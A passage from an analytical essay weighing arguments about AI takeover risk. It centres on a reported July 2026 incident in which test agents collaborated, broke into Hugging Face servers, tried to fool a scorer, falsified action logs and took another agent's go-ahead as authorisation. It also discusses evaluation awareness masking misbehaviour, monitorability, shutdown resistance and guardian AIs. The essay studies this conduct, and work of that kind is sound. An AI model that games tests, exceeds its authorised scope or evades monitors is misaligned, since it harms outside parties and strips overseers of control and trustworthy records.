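Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's published description of Claude 4, so the two may not have had the same experiment in mind. His main reply was that an intelligent agent will work out that it has to survive to achieve its goals, an idea called instrumental convergence. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, answered that this old assumption about intelligence is wrong, since a person fetching a cup of coffee doesn't first try to accumulate all the world's resources.

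Quanta Magazine is right that this experiment doesn't show a wish to survive. But Hinton's reply doesn't need such a wish, since it starts from a goal that people supply. Mitchell's coffee drinker cares about other things, but the researchers told the model that nothing else mattered. That more or less made it Russell's robot, and it behaved as he would have predicted. The objection also applies less to the blackmail study, where most models misbehaved even without an explicit goal.

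The magazine also consulted the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who thinks a machine could truly care about its survival only if, like a living body, it had to keep itself going. Such a machine would serve people poorly because it would sometimes put its own upkeep before its work. An agent that only imitates a motive can still do harm without caring about anything, though Di Paolo may be right about what caring requires.

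Mitchell worries about giving these systems access to things like bank accounts, because a system that is only playing a role could still do catastrophic damage. The essay's conclusion, however, was that there was no reason to fear that AI systems would trick or destroy us to avoid shutdown unless we told them to. Three months later, agents tried to trick someone even though their instructions prohibited it, but for reasons that had little to do with survival.

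### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI tests its models' hacking skills to learn which safeguards they need. In July 2026 it was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into software through a specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that there were 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved.

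OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and meant each to work alone. On 8 July one agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. In the following week, agents also gained control of a research cluster at OpenAI itself. Months later, Zvi still listed the extent of the 19 July events there as news.

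Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted computing credits that they value at about $400,000. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove confidential material from their report. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that same model, and the rest ran on an internal research model. Wijk and colleagues warn that GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries tended to adopt the agents' point of view and so may be too charitable. The investigators' counts are therefore more reliable than their explanation of why the agents acted as they did.

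### What the agents were after

Within hours of the first message, the agents could already produce the correct flag for any task by cheating. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and inferred that an automatic scorer would check how they got the flags. After that, they worked mostly on fooling this scorer, and some of them hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face.

OpenAI describes looking up solutions online as a main cause of the incident, while Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents wanted to understand the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, also gives wanting to understand the scorer as the most common reason for joining the attack. The two accounts overlap in describing agents that tried to pass a test by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check the agents were trying to get around, so they attacked another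 company without improving their scores.

Nothing in this incident looks like a survival instinct. Agents volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances, and some ended their runs early to gather information for the others. The investigators also found no agents aiming to rule anybody. The incident fits quite well with Zador and LeCun's claim that machines have no inborn drive to survive or dominate.

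The incident also supports the idea of instrumental convergence. The agents collected passwords, computing power and access because these helped them get a good score. OpenAI reports that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and pursued whatever might help the group. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. At least a fifth of the agents were interested in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% falsified some of those records. The falsified entries that the investigators found were small experiments and were easy to spot. Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer, though people read the same records.

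Models had shown a willingness to help other agents before. In April, Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study in which models acted to prevent the shutdown of other models, and did so more often when they knew the others existed. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying human loyalty or have a general aversion to harming other agents. OpenAI's explanation for its own case is more ordinary. The company trains its models to divide work among several agents, and it thinks the unauthorised messages began when that training carried over to situations where agents weren't supposed to communicate.

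OpenAI traced the cheating to training as well. During one training run that contributed to the research model, attempts to search for hidden files and probe the system's limits became more common, and training then rewarded them. OpenAI deliberately built in persistence, hacking skill and teamwork, which customers want, but nobody designed a swarm of agents that would attack another company. The rest of the behavior came from training that scored results. This fits the weaker version of premise 3, in which someone has to choose the features that make a machine dangerous but needn't foresee the danger.

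### Whether the agents did as people asked

Constantin reports LeCun as saying that the agents did what people asked and that their test environments, or sandboxes, were badly designed. Some early accounts supported the first claim. A July article in Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it had been mapping out what it could do, somewhat cautiously. OpenAI had also said that the models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the test.

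The investigators' findings a month later make it hard to accept this half of LeCun's explanation, that the agents were doing exactly what they were asked. The instructions told each agent to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as outside the scope of their task and joined it anyway.

LeCun could answer that the agents got their goal from people, since OpenAI had set them a test and trained them to score well. That is true, and it is a good reply to anyone who thinks the agents had developed ambitions of their own. But Russell has long feared machines that pursue the goal they were given by means nobody wanted, and these agents did that.

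A better defence is that the agents had mixed instructions. They had learned to cooperate with other agents, and on the message board they received hundreds of requests that they may have taken for orders. OpenAI describes one agent that was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped because it had no permission to harm them. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

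Some agents refused to join the attack, writing that it was clearly unethical, and a few took destructive steps to stop others from transferring private data. They seem to have been a minority. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. That share probably overstates how willing agents generally were, because those that disapproved had more reason to leave the board before it began.

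### Whether the sandboxes were to blame

The second half of LeCun's explanation is much better supported. OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but wasn't running it on these tests. It now estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during the test can fall by a factor of more than 100 when they run with the instructions and software it uses in its public products.

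These are OpenAI's own estimates, made afterwards, when it knew what to look for. We also can't assume that a hundredfold reduction would have left seven of the 700 attackers, because the agents recruited one another. A large enough reduction might have prevented the message board from forming at all, or a few persistent agents might have been enough to start it. Still, if the estimates are roughly right, LeCun's phrase "totally preventable" is fair.

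He is too harsh in one respect. OpenAI had tested its sandboxes, and the agents got out through flaws that nobody had known about. A builder can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about, though it can keep watch in case there is one. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Better sandboxes would have kept the agents in but wouldn't have stopped them from trying to cheat.

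OpenAI left safeguards off because it wanted to know what the models could do without them, which is how it decides which safeguards the public versions need. Any careful builder has this difficulty, because finding out how dangerous a model is requires letting it try dangerous things.

### A careless builder

Even if LeCun is right about the sandboxes, his explanation counts against premise 4, because one of the best-funded AI laboratories in the world failed to use its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were getting out of their test environments.

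If LeCun said that OpenAI isn't competent, premise 4 would be about builders who may not be building the most capable machines. His old question of who would be stupid enough to leave out safeguards is much less reassuring if the answer includes a company with OpenAI's money and staff.

Defenders of careful design have a better reply: builders take more care when they think more is at stake. OpenAI thought it was running a routine test, and nothing irreversible happened. The attack faded once many of the agents' runs had ended and Hugging Face had cut off their access. After the incident, OpenAI required monitoring when training and testing its stronger models with tools, began building more isolated sandboxes, and started training models to stop when a task is impossible.

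This reply works as long as builders judge the stakes correctly beforehand. OpenAI misjudged them in July, and it now calls the incident a "warning shot". The reply also makes the argument depend much less on premise 4 and more on premise 5, because a builder who becomes careful after an accident has to be able to recover from it.

### Evidence for careful design

Agents other than OpenAI's have also exceeded their instructions. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of agents from other companies improvising message boards, and the UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in its cyber tests, all in 10 of the 122 runs. One run in twelve is a high rate for systems that companies run in large numbers, though a defender of careful design can point to the 112 runs with no such actions. If the runs were independent, someone who started 50 would have about a 99% chance of at least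 one unsanctioned action.

Builders have also had some success at removing known faults. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers, AI systems that do the work of safety researchers, had mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. Ten is a small sample, and a method that works three times in four would succeed on all ten about once in 18 attempts. The systems were also working on failures that had already been identified, whereas in July OpenAI's leaders hadn't grasped that their agents were organising. But if machines can do more of this repair work, builders could correct known faults much faster.

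The best evidence for premise 4 came in September. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in the company's own tests. As we would expect if the argument from careful design is right, a builder looked for a dangerous tendency, found one and gave up a release because of it. OpenAI had also paused some of its training that summer.

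Holding back a release protects customers, but OpenAI had never meant to release the model behind most of the July attack. To be safe from such a model, a company also has to be careful with it internally. Outsiders can't tell from the later release of GPT-6.2 Astra alone whether OpenAI fixed the fault it found in GPT-6.1 or only reduced it to a level it could accept.

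## Whether mistakes would be corrected in time

The July attack did no irreversible damage, and OpenAI changed its tests afterwards. According to Premise 5, as machines become more capable, people will continue to notice when something goes wrong and repair the fault while they still can.

### Five places to stop

Swoboda and colleagues turned the popular version of this premise into a formal argument, the checkpoints argument. It grants that someone might build a superintelligence whose goals conflict with ours, and it runs as follows:

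1. A superintelligent AI would have to get past several checkpoints before it could threaten humanity.
2. The checkpoints include people's decisions to build it, to give up control of the resources it needs, to automate the economy fully and to give it access to weapons of mass destruction, as well as their ability to switch it off.
3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

The conclusion is that people can prevent the catastrophe by deciding well at these points.

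Pinker advised against building a Doomsday Computer. Richards and colleagues discussed a machine's resources, automation and weapons. They pointed out that it would depend on human labour and could hurt us physically only if it had access to the right equipment. They also thought that if governments were building autonomous weapons of mass destruction, we should do everything we could to stop them.

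In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, used the off-switch argument to dismiss the idea of AI wiping out humanity. "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" he asked, suggesting that they would then turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning that AI posed an existential risk, though Swoboda and colleagues note that he was thinking more of malicious use than of superintelligence. The two views are compatible, but malicious use weakens his earlier argument, because the person with access to the switch may want the machine to keep running.

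The conclusion of the checkpoints argument, that people can prevent the catastrophe, is also weaker than premise 5, that they will. A driver who passes five petrol stations can still run out of petrol. People would have to recognise a checkpoint when they reached it, agree on what to do and do it in time.

### Before anyone builds it

Swoboda and colleagues think the decision to build is the most promising checkpoint, but they doubt that people would recognise it. Models have acquired abilities that their developers didn't predict. Researchers' tools for looking inside a model can produce explanations that are plausible but wrong. Scientific progress is also uneven, so a breakthrough could shorten the time available.

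The disagreement among experts makes their doubt more credible. LeCun, once Meta's chief AI scientist, called an AI takeover science fiction in October 2026. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote the same year that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that people might lose control of it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The checkpoint is very close if Wang is right but may be years away if LeCun is, and there is no agreed test for deciding which of them is right.

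Recognising danger wouldn't be enough without cooperation. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. None of the leading laboratories joined. Swoboda and colleagues infer that we have no good reason to expect responsible behaviour when the stakes are highest. That goes a bit far, since the laboratories may have ignored the letter because they saw nothing dangerous in the models of 2023. OpenAI did pause some of its training in 2026, but only after its agents had attacked another company. If builders tend to stop only after a failure, premise 5 depends heavily on what they can learn from failures.

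### After it exists

Swoboda and colleagues think that anyone relying on the remaining checkpoints underestimates a superintelligence. They use Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain, including planning and persuasion. It could make money on the financial markets, sway public opinion with fake videos and break into weapons facilities through unknown flaws in their software. Before anyone tried to switch it off, it could keep backups in several countries or make itself so necessary to power grids and banks that a shutdown would hurt millions of people. It could also threaten to retaliate.

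A premise of the checkpoints argument is that someone has built a superintelligence, so its critics can fairly appeal to the definition of one. But that definition covers only how well the machine thinks, and the dispute is over how much thinking can achieve. Richards and colleagues had said that the machine would need people to mine its copper and run its power stations. Swoboda and colleagues answer that it would probably find ways to get resources without human help, but their main example is trading, and the machine could not buy copper unless somebody mined it. The machine would also need time to spread its backups and make itself indispensable, and people might notice during that time. Swoboda and colleagues assume that it would finish before people stopped it, just as Schmidt assumed that people would stop it in time.

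The point about dependence is the most convincing, because it doesn't require a superintelligence. In 2019, Russell said of Facebook's platform, which wasn't especially smart, that "we cannot switch it off", because it belongs to a corporation that exists to make a profit. A machine that is uncertain about its objective might let people switch it off, as in the off-switch game, but its owners could still have strong reasons not to.

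### Learning from crashes

LeCun expects timely correction because of the history of engineering. Besides the early jetliners that lost wings, he mentioned in 2019 that early cars had no seat belts and roads had no speed limits. 박 reports that he was still comparing AI with jets in Seoul in October 2026. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, an undated summary of a conference session, reports that he expects future AI systems to be safe by construction. At the session, he compared the risk to that of flying, which careful engineering and regulation have made small.

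People flew on jets before anyone had a complete theory of jet travel. AI researchers have mostly worked the same way, by trying things, fixing what broke and explaining it afterwards, and LeCun has been very successful with this method. Russell wants a sound theory first. The success of trial and error in making AI more capable is only weak evidence that it will also make AI safe, because a failed attempt to build a better model usually wastes only time and money.

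Learning from failure requires finding its cause, as the history of the Comet, the first jet airliner, shows. One broke up over the Mediterranean in January 1954. The airline grounded its Comets, engineers modified everything they suspected, and flights resumed in March although nobody had found the cause. About two weeks later another Comet broke up. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure to simulate repeated flights until the metal cracked from fatigue. Manufacturers have designed against that kind of cracking ever since.

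Engineers could learn this because nobody could overlook the crashes, the industry survived them, and investigators eventually found the cause. Each of these conditions is harder to meet with a machine that might dominate us.

### Faults that don't show up in tests

Unlike a fuselage, which behaves the same way in a water tank as in the sky, a language model may behave differently in tests than in use, because it can sometimes tell that it is being tested. This ability is called evaluation awareness.

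In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research reported an attempt to train models out of covert behaviour, such as hiding a mistake or deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI's o3 acted covertly in 13% of cases before the training and in 0.4% afterwards. But after the training, the models' written reasoning also showed more awareness of being tested. The researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour, which was less common when models thought they were being tested than when they didn't.

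This makes a falling score hard to interpret. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. Then

measured rate = real rate × (1 − share of tests the model recognises).

Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, but misbehaves in 10% of real cases. If it recognises none of the tests, its developers measure a misbehaviour rate of 10%. If it recognises 80% of them, they measure 2%, and if it recognises 95%, they measure 0.5%. The measured rate has fallen twentyfold, although the model's behaviour outside the tests hasn't changed. The real models weren't this consistent, so some of the improvement in o3 was probably genuine, but we can't tell how much from the score alone.

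Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, and outside researchers uncovered the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on the road. AI developers can likewise monitor whether their models behave differently in real use than in tests. They can also make the tests more realistic, though a more capable model may be better at spotting the remaining differences from real use.

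Another way to find a hidden fault is to read what the model writes while it reasons. Monitorability is how well a person or a program can tell from this reasoning, and from the model's other output, what the model is really doing. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability was reduced. This counts against premise 5 in particular, because OpenAI expects to catch another attack like July's with monitors that check written reasoning. People can still monitor a model's actions, such as which computers it contacts, but only after the model has started acting.

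### Failures that people survive

Even the worst air crash leaves other people alive to investigate it. Domination is irreversible by definition, so people would have to learn from smaller failures how to prevent it, and those failures would have to happen first.

LeCun expects developers to correct mistakes in time, because he thinks AI improves gradually. The July attack supports his view. It exposed a fault in OpenAI's agents that the company hadn't foreseen. The agents could break into another company's servers but could not have kept control of them against everyone else. If dangerous tendencies generally appear in machines too weak to do lasting harm, developers will have plenty of chances to study those tendencies.

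However, some tendencies may appear only when a machine can act on them. An agent that can't get out of its sandbox provides no evidence about what it would do outside. A machine that wanted control and could judge its own chances would also have a reason to wait until they were good. LeCun could reply that weaker machines would judge their chances badly, so some would try too early and give people a warning. That seems likely if many developers build many such machines, but we can't count on it.

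The speed at which a failure spreads also matters. In 2019, when he was still calm, Bengio warned LeCun that more powerful agents would leave people less time to react. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he says that he should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier, and he wants companies to stop developing ever more capable systems.

### Finding the cause

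People who have seen and survived a failure still need to know what to repair. LeCun thinks they already know this for this year's incidents, which he blames on poor cybersecurity. In Seoul he called this an engineering problem, according to 박. Others also think the incidents were preventable. Forlini cites the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who called the Hugging Face attack the responsibility of OpenAI's management.

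AI developers have one advantage over the Comet's investigators, who couldn't fly the lost aircraft again. Developers can run the same model a thousand times, change one instruction and see what difference it makes. Researchers at Google DeepMind used this method to show that clearer instructions stopped Gemini from resisting shutdown. LeCun also expected machines to be easier to correct than people. He wrote in 2019 that laws and schooling influence people only from outside, whereas engineers can edit a machine's objective directly.

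But flaws in the sandbox explain only how the agents got out. OpenAI also had to explain why they tried, and found that part of the reason was a training run that had rewarded similar behaviour. Retraining a model is less precise than editing an objective, because it changes billions of weights whose individual roles nobody fully understands. Developers are then in much the same position as the Comet engineers who modified everything they suspected. They have to test whether the repair worked, but the model may recognise that it is being tested.

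### Attacking the machine

In 2019, LeCun proposed further defences in case the safeguards in a machine's objective failed, including physical force. He argued that the laws of physics limit a machine's power however intelligent it is, and that its size and needs make it vulnerable to physical attack. A virus, for example, can kill a person despite being far less intelligent.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks greater intelligence always wins. A data centre can't move, and it stops working without electricity and cooling. The most capable models also need a lot of specialised hardware, so they can't easily run undetected on stolen laptops. But to shut the machine down, people would have to know they were in danger, know where it was running, and accept the loss of everything else that depended on the same computers. The virus comparison also counts against LeCun's argument, because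 a virus that kills one person leaves billions of others alive, and a machine with copies in several countries could similarly survive the loss of one data centre.

### Setting one machine to guard another

His last defence was a second machine, designed solely to neutralise the first. He said the second machine would always win if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He thought of such machines as police officers with jurisdiction only over AI systems.

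Russell called the defences he had just read "frankly terrifying" and supposed that the American gun lobby would approve. LeCun couldn't tell whether Russell meant him or Zador, who had suggested protector robots. Bengio took Russell's objection to be that we might end up worse off, because the protector robots would have weapons and could be misaligned too.

That objection is strong against armed robots and weaker against a guardian that can only block actions or raise an alarm. Bengio is now developing a guardian of this limited kind himself, the Scientist AI described earlier. His nonprofit, LawZero, has received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). He evidently doesn't think a guardian will be enough, since he also wants controls on AI like those on nuclear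 arms.

LeCun's claim about specialised machines is too strong. A chess program beats a chatbot at chess because both have to play by the same rules, while a machine trying to escape control can choose between hacking, fraud and persuasion. A machine that has to stop all of these is not very specialised. Even at chess, the specialist program Stockfish lost in 2017 to AlphaZero, whose method also mastered Go and shogi, although critics questioned whether the match was fair.

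A guardian has other advantages, since it can work openly with its owner's help, inspect the other machine's records and call in people when it is unsure. But it has to correctly judge what it sees. When GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of the July attack for the investigators, its summaries tended to adopt the attackers' point of view. A guardian trained much like the machine it watches may have the same blind spots.

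### The climber and the chalk

So far both sides have assumed that safety work at least does no harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, question this. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. Chalk will help her climb higher, but it won't prevent the fall, so by handing it over you exchange a few broken bones for a probable death. They think that safety work on AI may be like the chalk, and they set out the argument in four premises:

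1. An AI safety failure will occur.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the outcome to be.
3. If we take safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so the incidents of 2026 don't count. Suppose that a failure today would kill 10,000 people and that the number doubles every year as AI becomes more powerful:

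- Without a safeguard, the first failure comes after one year and kills 10,000 × 2 = 20,000 people.
- With the safeguard, it comes after six years and kills 10,000 × 2⁶ = 640,000 people.

The argument doesn't apply to all safety measures. For example, sterilising a scalpel doesn't make scalpels more dangerous later. Cappelen and colleagues also exempt aircraft, although they admit that safety checklists may have encouraged bigger planes and therefore deadlier crashes. They think the benefits of air travel easily outweigh this, but they would worry more if we were heading for aircraft that carried millions of people.

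### What the safeguards would have to achieve

An optimist can reject the first premise by arguing that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. In the example, the safeguard would need about a 97% chance of preventing failure altogether to be better than doing nothing. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that we can achieve that, because every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices. Safety also takes precision, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage. If powerful AI helps to protect us, they expect the balance between protection and danger to fluctuate, and a single bad period could lead to disaster.

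People could also try to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. The safeguard in the example would then have to reduce the deaths by a factor of more than 32. Cappelen and colleagues think that this runs into the same obstacles, and that undoing harm is harder than preventing it. Anyone can make ripples in a pond by throwing a stone, but smoothing them out is very difficult. They make an exception for measures that work like handles fixed to the rock. Handles make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab if she slips, so she may be better off with them even though she climbs higher.

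Other replies concern what happens after the first failure. A serious accident might teach us more than a minor one, or the benefits of AI might outweigh even a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues answer that their reasoning applies again to every later rise in AI capabilities, and that betting on enormous benefits is highly speculative.

They find it harder to dismiss a case in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and finally a city of 400,000. You can save only the village, and if you do, the first successful attack will be larger, but obviously you should still save it. They accept this but question whether AI is similar. The destruction of the village might lead the town to improve its security, and a good safety record might attract investment that brings the final disaster sooner.

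The village shows the main weakness of their argument. An AI system without safeguards could fail more than once. If it failed every year in the numerical example, it would kill 1.26 million people by the end of the sixth year, almost twice as many as the single late failure would. Leaving out the safeguard is better only if the first failure leads people to stop or to make the next system much safer. So the case against safety work, like premise 5, depends on people learning from failure.

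Cappelen and colleagues present their argument as a puzzle whose conclusion most readers will find hard to believe, and they don't show that the kind of failure they describe is certain. But they give builders a reason to distinguish between safeguards. Training that teaches a model to pass tests without removing the fault is like the chalk, because it makes builders confident enough to build a more powerful model next. A secure sandbox is more like the handles, because it contains an agent that misbehaves and lets people see what it tried to do.

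## Whether every builder would be careful

One company could find a safe design and follow it while another built something dangerous. Bengio worried in 2019 that a single stupid or greedy person might be enough to cause disaster, even with a machine that wasn't superintelligent. If enough people are building these machines, someone may well leave out the safeguards, though LeCun couldn't imagine anyone stupid enough to do that, which he likened to building a car without brakes.

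### Twenty builders

Suppose that *n* builders each have a probability *p* of a serious lapse in any given year. If the lapses are independent, the chance of at least one in *t* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*).

| Builders | Yearly risk for each | Chance of at least one lapse in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 63% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 39% |
| 19 careful, 1 reckless | 0.1% for the careful, 10% for the reckless | 46% |

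The last row shows why Bengio worried about individuals. Nineteen of the builders in that row are ten times as careful as those in the first row, but one reckless competitor brings the risk most of the way back to the first row's level.

Nobody has measured these risks, so the figures only illustrate how they add up. The formula also holds only if builders lapse independently. In practice, builders use similar training methods and hire each other's staff, so many of them may have the same flaw at once. If all twenty builders in the first row lapsed together or not at all, the chance of any lapse in five years would be only about 5%, but people would have to deal with twenty lapses at the same time.

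A lapse also falls far short of domination. The attack on Hugging Face was a serious lapse, and people contained it. If one lapse in a hundred led to domination, the 63% in the first row would become a 1% chance of domination. Careful builders could also use their own machines to contain a careless builder's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best defences against AI built carelessly or used maliciously. That is plausible as long as the careful builders have the stronger machines. The arithmetic is therefore a reason to expect some serious lapses, but the danger depends on how many of them people can contain.

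### The argument from human frailty

Some sceptics agree with Bengio about people but draw a more comfortable conclusion. If disasters start with somebody's carelessness or greed, we should work on carelessness and greed, which we have reason to do anyway, and stop worrying about machines taking over. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. They count as frailties the ordinary limits of people who design, use or regulate AI, such as poor foresight, recklessness and selfishness. In their formal version, the argument runs as follows:

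1. AI poses an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part.
2. If that is so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. So people can reduce the risk in this way.
4. We have other good reasons to reduce those frailties.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

The conclusion is that there is little need to do so.

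Swoboda and colleagues test the first premise with a case in which researchers work separately and each behave sensibly, but their results are dangerous in combination. A defender can reply that failing to think about the combination is itself a frailty. They see some merit in this reply, but if we trace every harm to somebody's frailty, the premise becomes trivially true, and as unhelpful as advising a pilot to avoid accidents by not making mistakes. To give useful advice, the defender has to say which mistakes matter, and finding that out may require studying the takeover scenarios that we should neglect if the conclusion is right.

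Premise 4 of the argument from careful design can become trivial in the same way. If a competent builder is defined as one whose machines never cause a catastrophe, no catastrophe could count against the premise. To make the premise a real prediction, its defenders have to identify the competent builders in advance, perhaps by their staff, budget and record. OpenAI would have been near the top of most such lists before July 2026.

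Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that people can overcome their frailties well enough. Hinton and LeCun are both leading experts, but they disagree so widely about the risks of AI that at least one must be fundamentally wrong. A builder who wants to be careful still has to decide which of them to believe.

### What care costs

Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the careful company, had promised to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* describes the change as a choice to race competitors instead of delaying risky AI. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

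This policy makes some sense, because if the most careful company stops alone, less careful ones will build the most capable machines, and the world may be no safer. But if every company reasons like this, none will stop, even if they would all prefer a general pause. The physicist Max Tegmark blames the companies for this predicament. According to Atlas Daily, he told Axios that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

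According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that pauses for six weeks loses about half its lead if it was three months ahead, and falls behind if it was one month ahead.

Open-weight models make this harder. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them, train them further to remove their safeguards, and keep using them even if the developer later withdraws them. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that careful companies keep under control today may be available to almost anyone a few months later. The calculation would then have to include far more than twenty builders. Defenders would have better models than attackers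 by then, but would have had only those few months to prepare.

Some people running these companies doubt that the industry will be careful enough by itself. Wang thinks society should refuse to hand over control to AI, and says avoiding a handover will probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path". The Free Press Journal notes that he doesn't say whether his own company, Meta, is on that path.

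### What carelessness costs

Companies also have selfish reasons to be careful. A customer whose agent deletes the accounts will look for another supplier. Amodei thinks competition for staff also encourages companies to be careful, and he calls the result a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

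Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but warns that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much it matters to recruits. He also points out that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, so it encourages its competitors to build superintelligence faster as well as more safely. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

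Customers reward only the care they can see. Atlas Daily reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts after the company publicly refused demands from the Pentagon. But subscribers can't tell whether the company's monitors were running during an internal test, which is what mattered in July.

Legal liability reaches further, because a court can examine what happened inside a company. Amodei wants AI companies to remain responsible for harm they cause by not taking reasonable care, even if they followed every safety rule. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability isn't enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned.

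One reason a company might not be careful is that it can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is considering a training run that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage to the world is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion, so it has no financial reason to spend $2 billion on a safeguard that would remove the risk. Liability works well for accidents that a company can pay for, but it works worst for domination, because there might be no court left to sue in.

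### Pauses that outsiders can't check

Several companies slowed down in 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers had already switched from making models more capable to working on safety and security, and more than 100 others were to follow. Amodei said that no incident had forced the delay and that he would extend it if the work wasn't far enough along by January.

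*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software engineer's blog Tech Trenches, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pause had happened. Nobody outside saw the original date, and the company decides for itself when the work is good enough. The blogger does believe there was some delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned one of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow it down relative to its competitors.

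Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Anthropic's shares rose by about 9% on the day of the announcement. But index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence that the market rewards caution. The company had also released two new models earlier in the month, so the delay didn't interrupt current sales.

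Evaluators who work inside a company could check claims like these. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has begun to work with outside evaluators who have roughly the access of employees, and that OpenAI now allows some form of the same arrangement. This is a real improvement on relying on a company's announcements. An evaluator could have noticed in July that nobody had switched on the monitors. But as long as evaluators are there by invitation, the company might not have had to act on what they found.

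### What had become law by December

Amodei now applies Bengio's point to companies. He welcomes voluntary commitments but says that the public is in danger if even one company backs out of them, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). His essay therefore proposes a federal law with five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks of a model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
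- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, with the power to block dangerous ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model to develop its successors.
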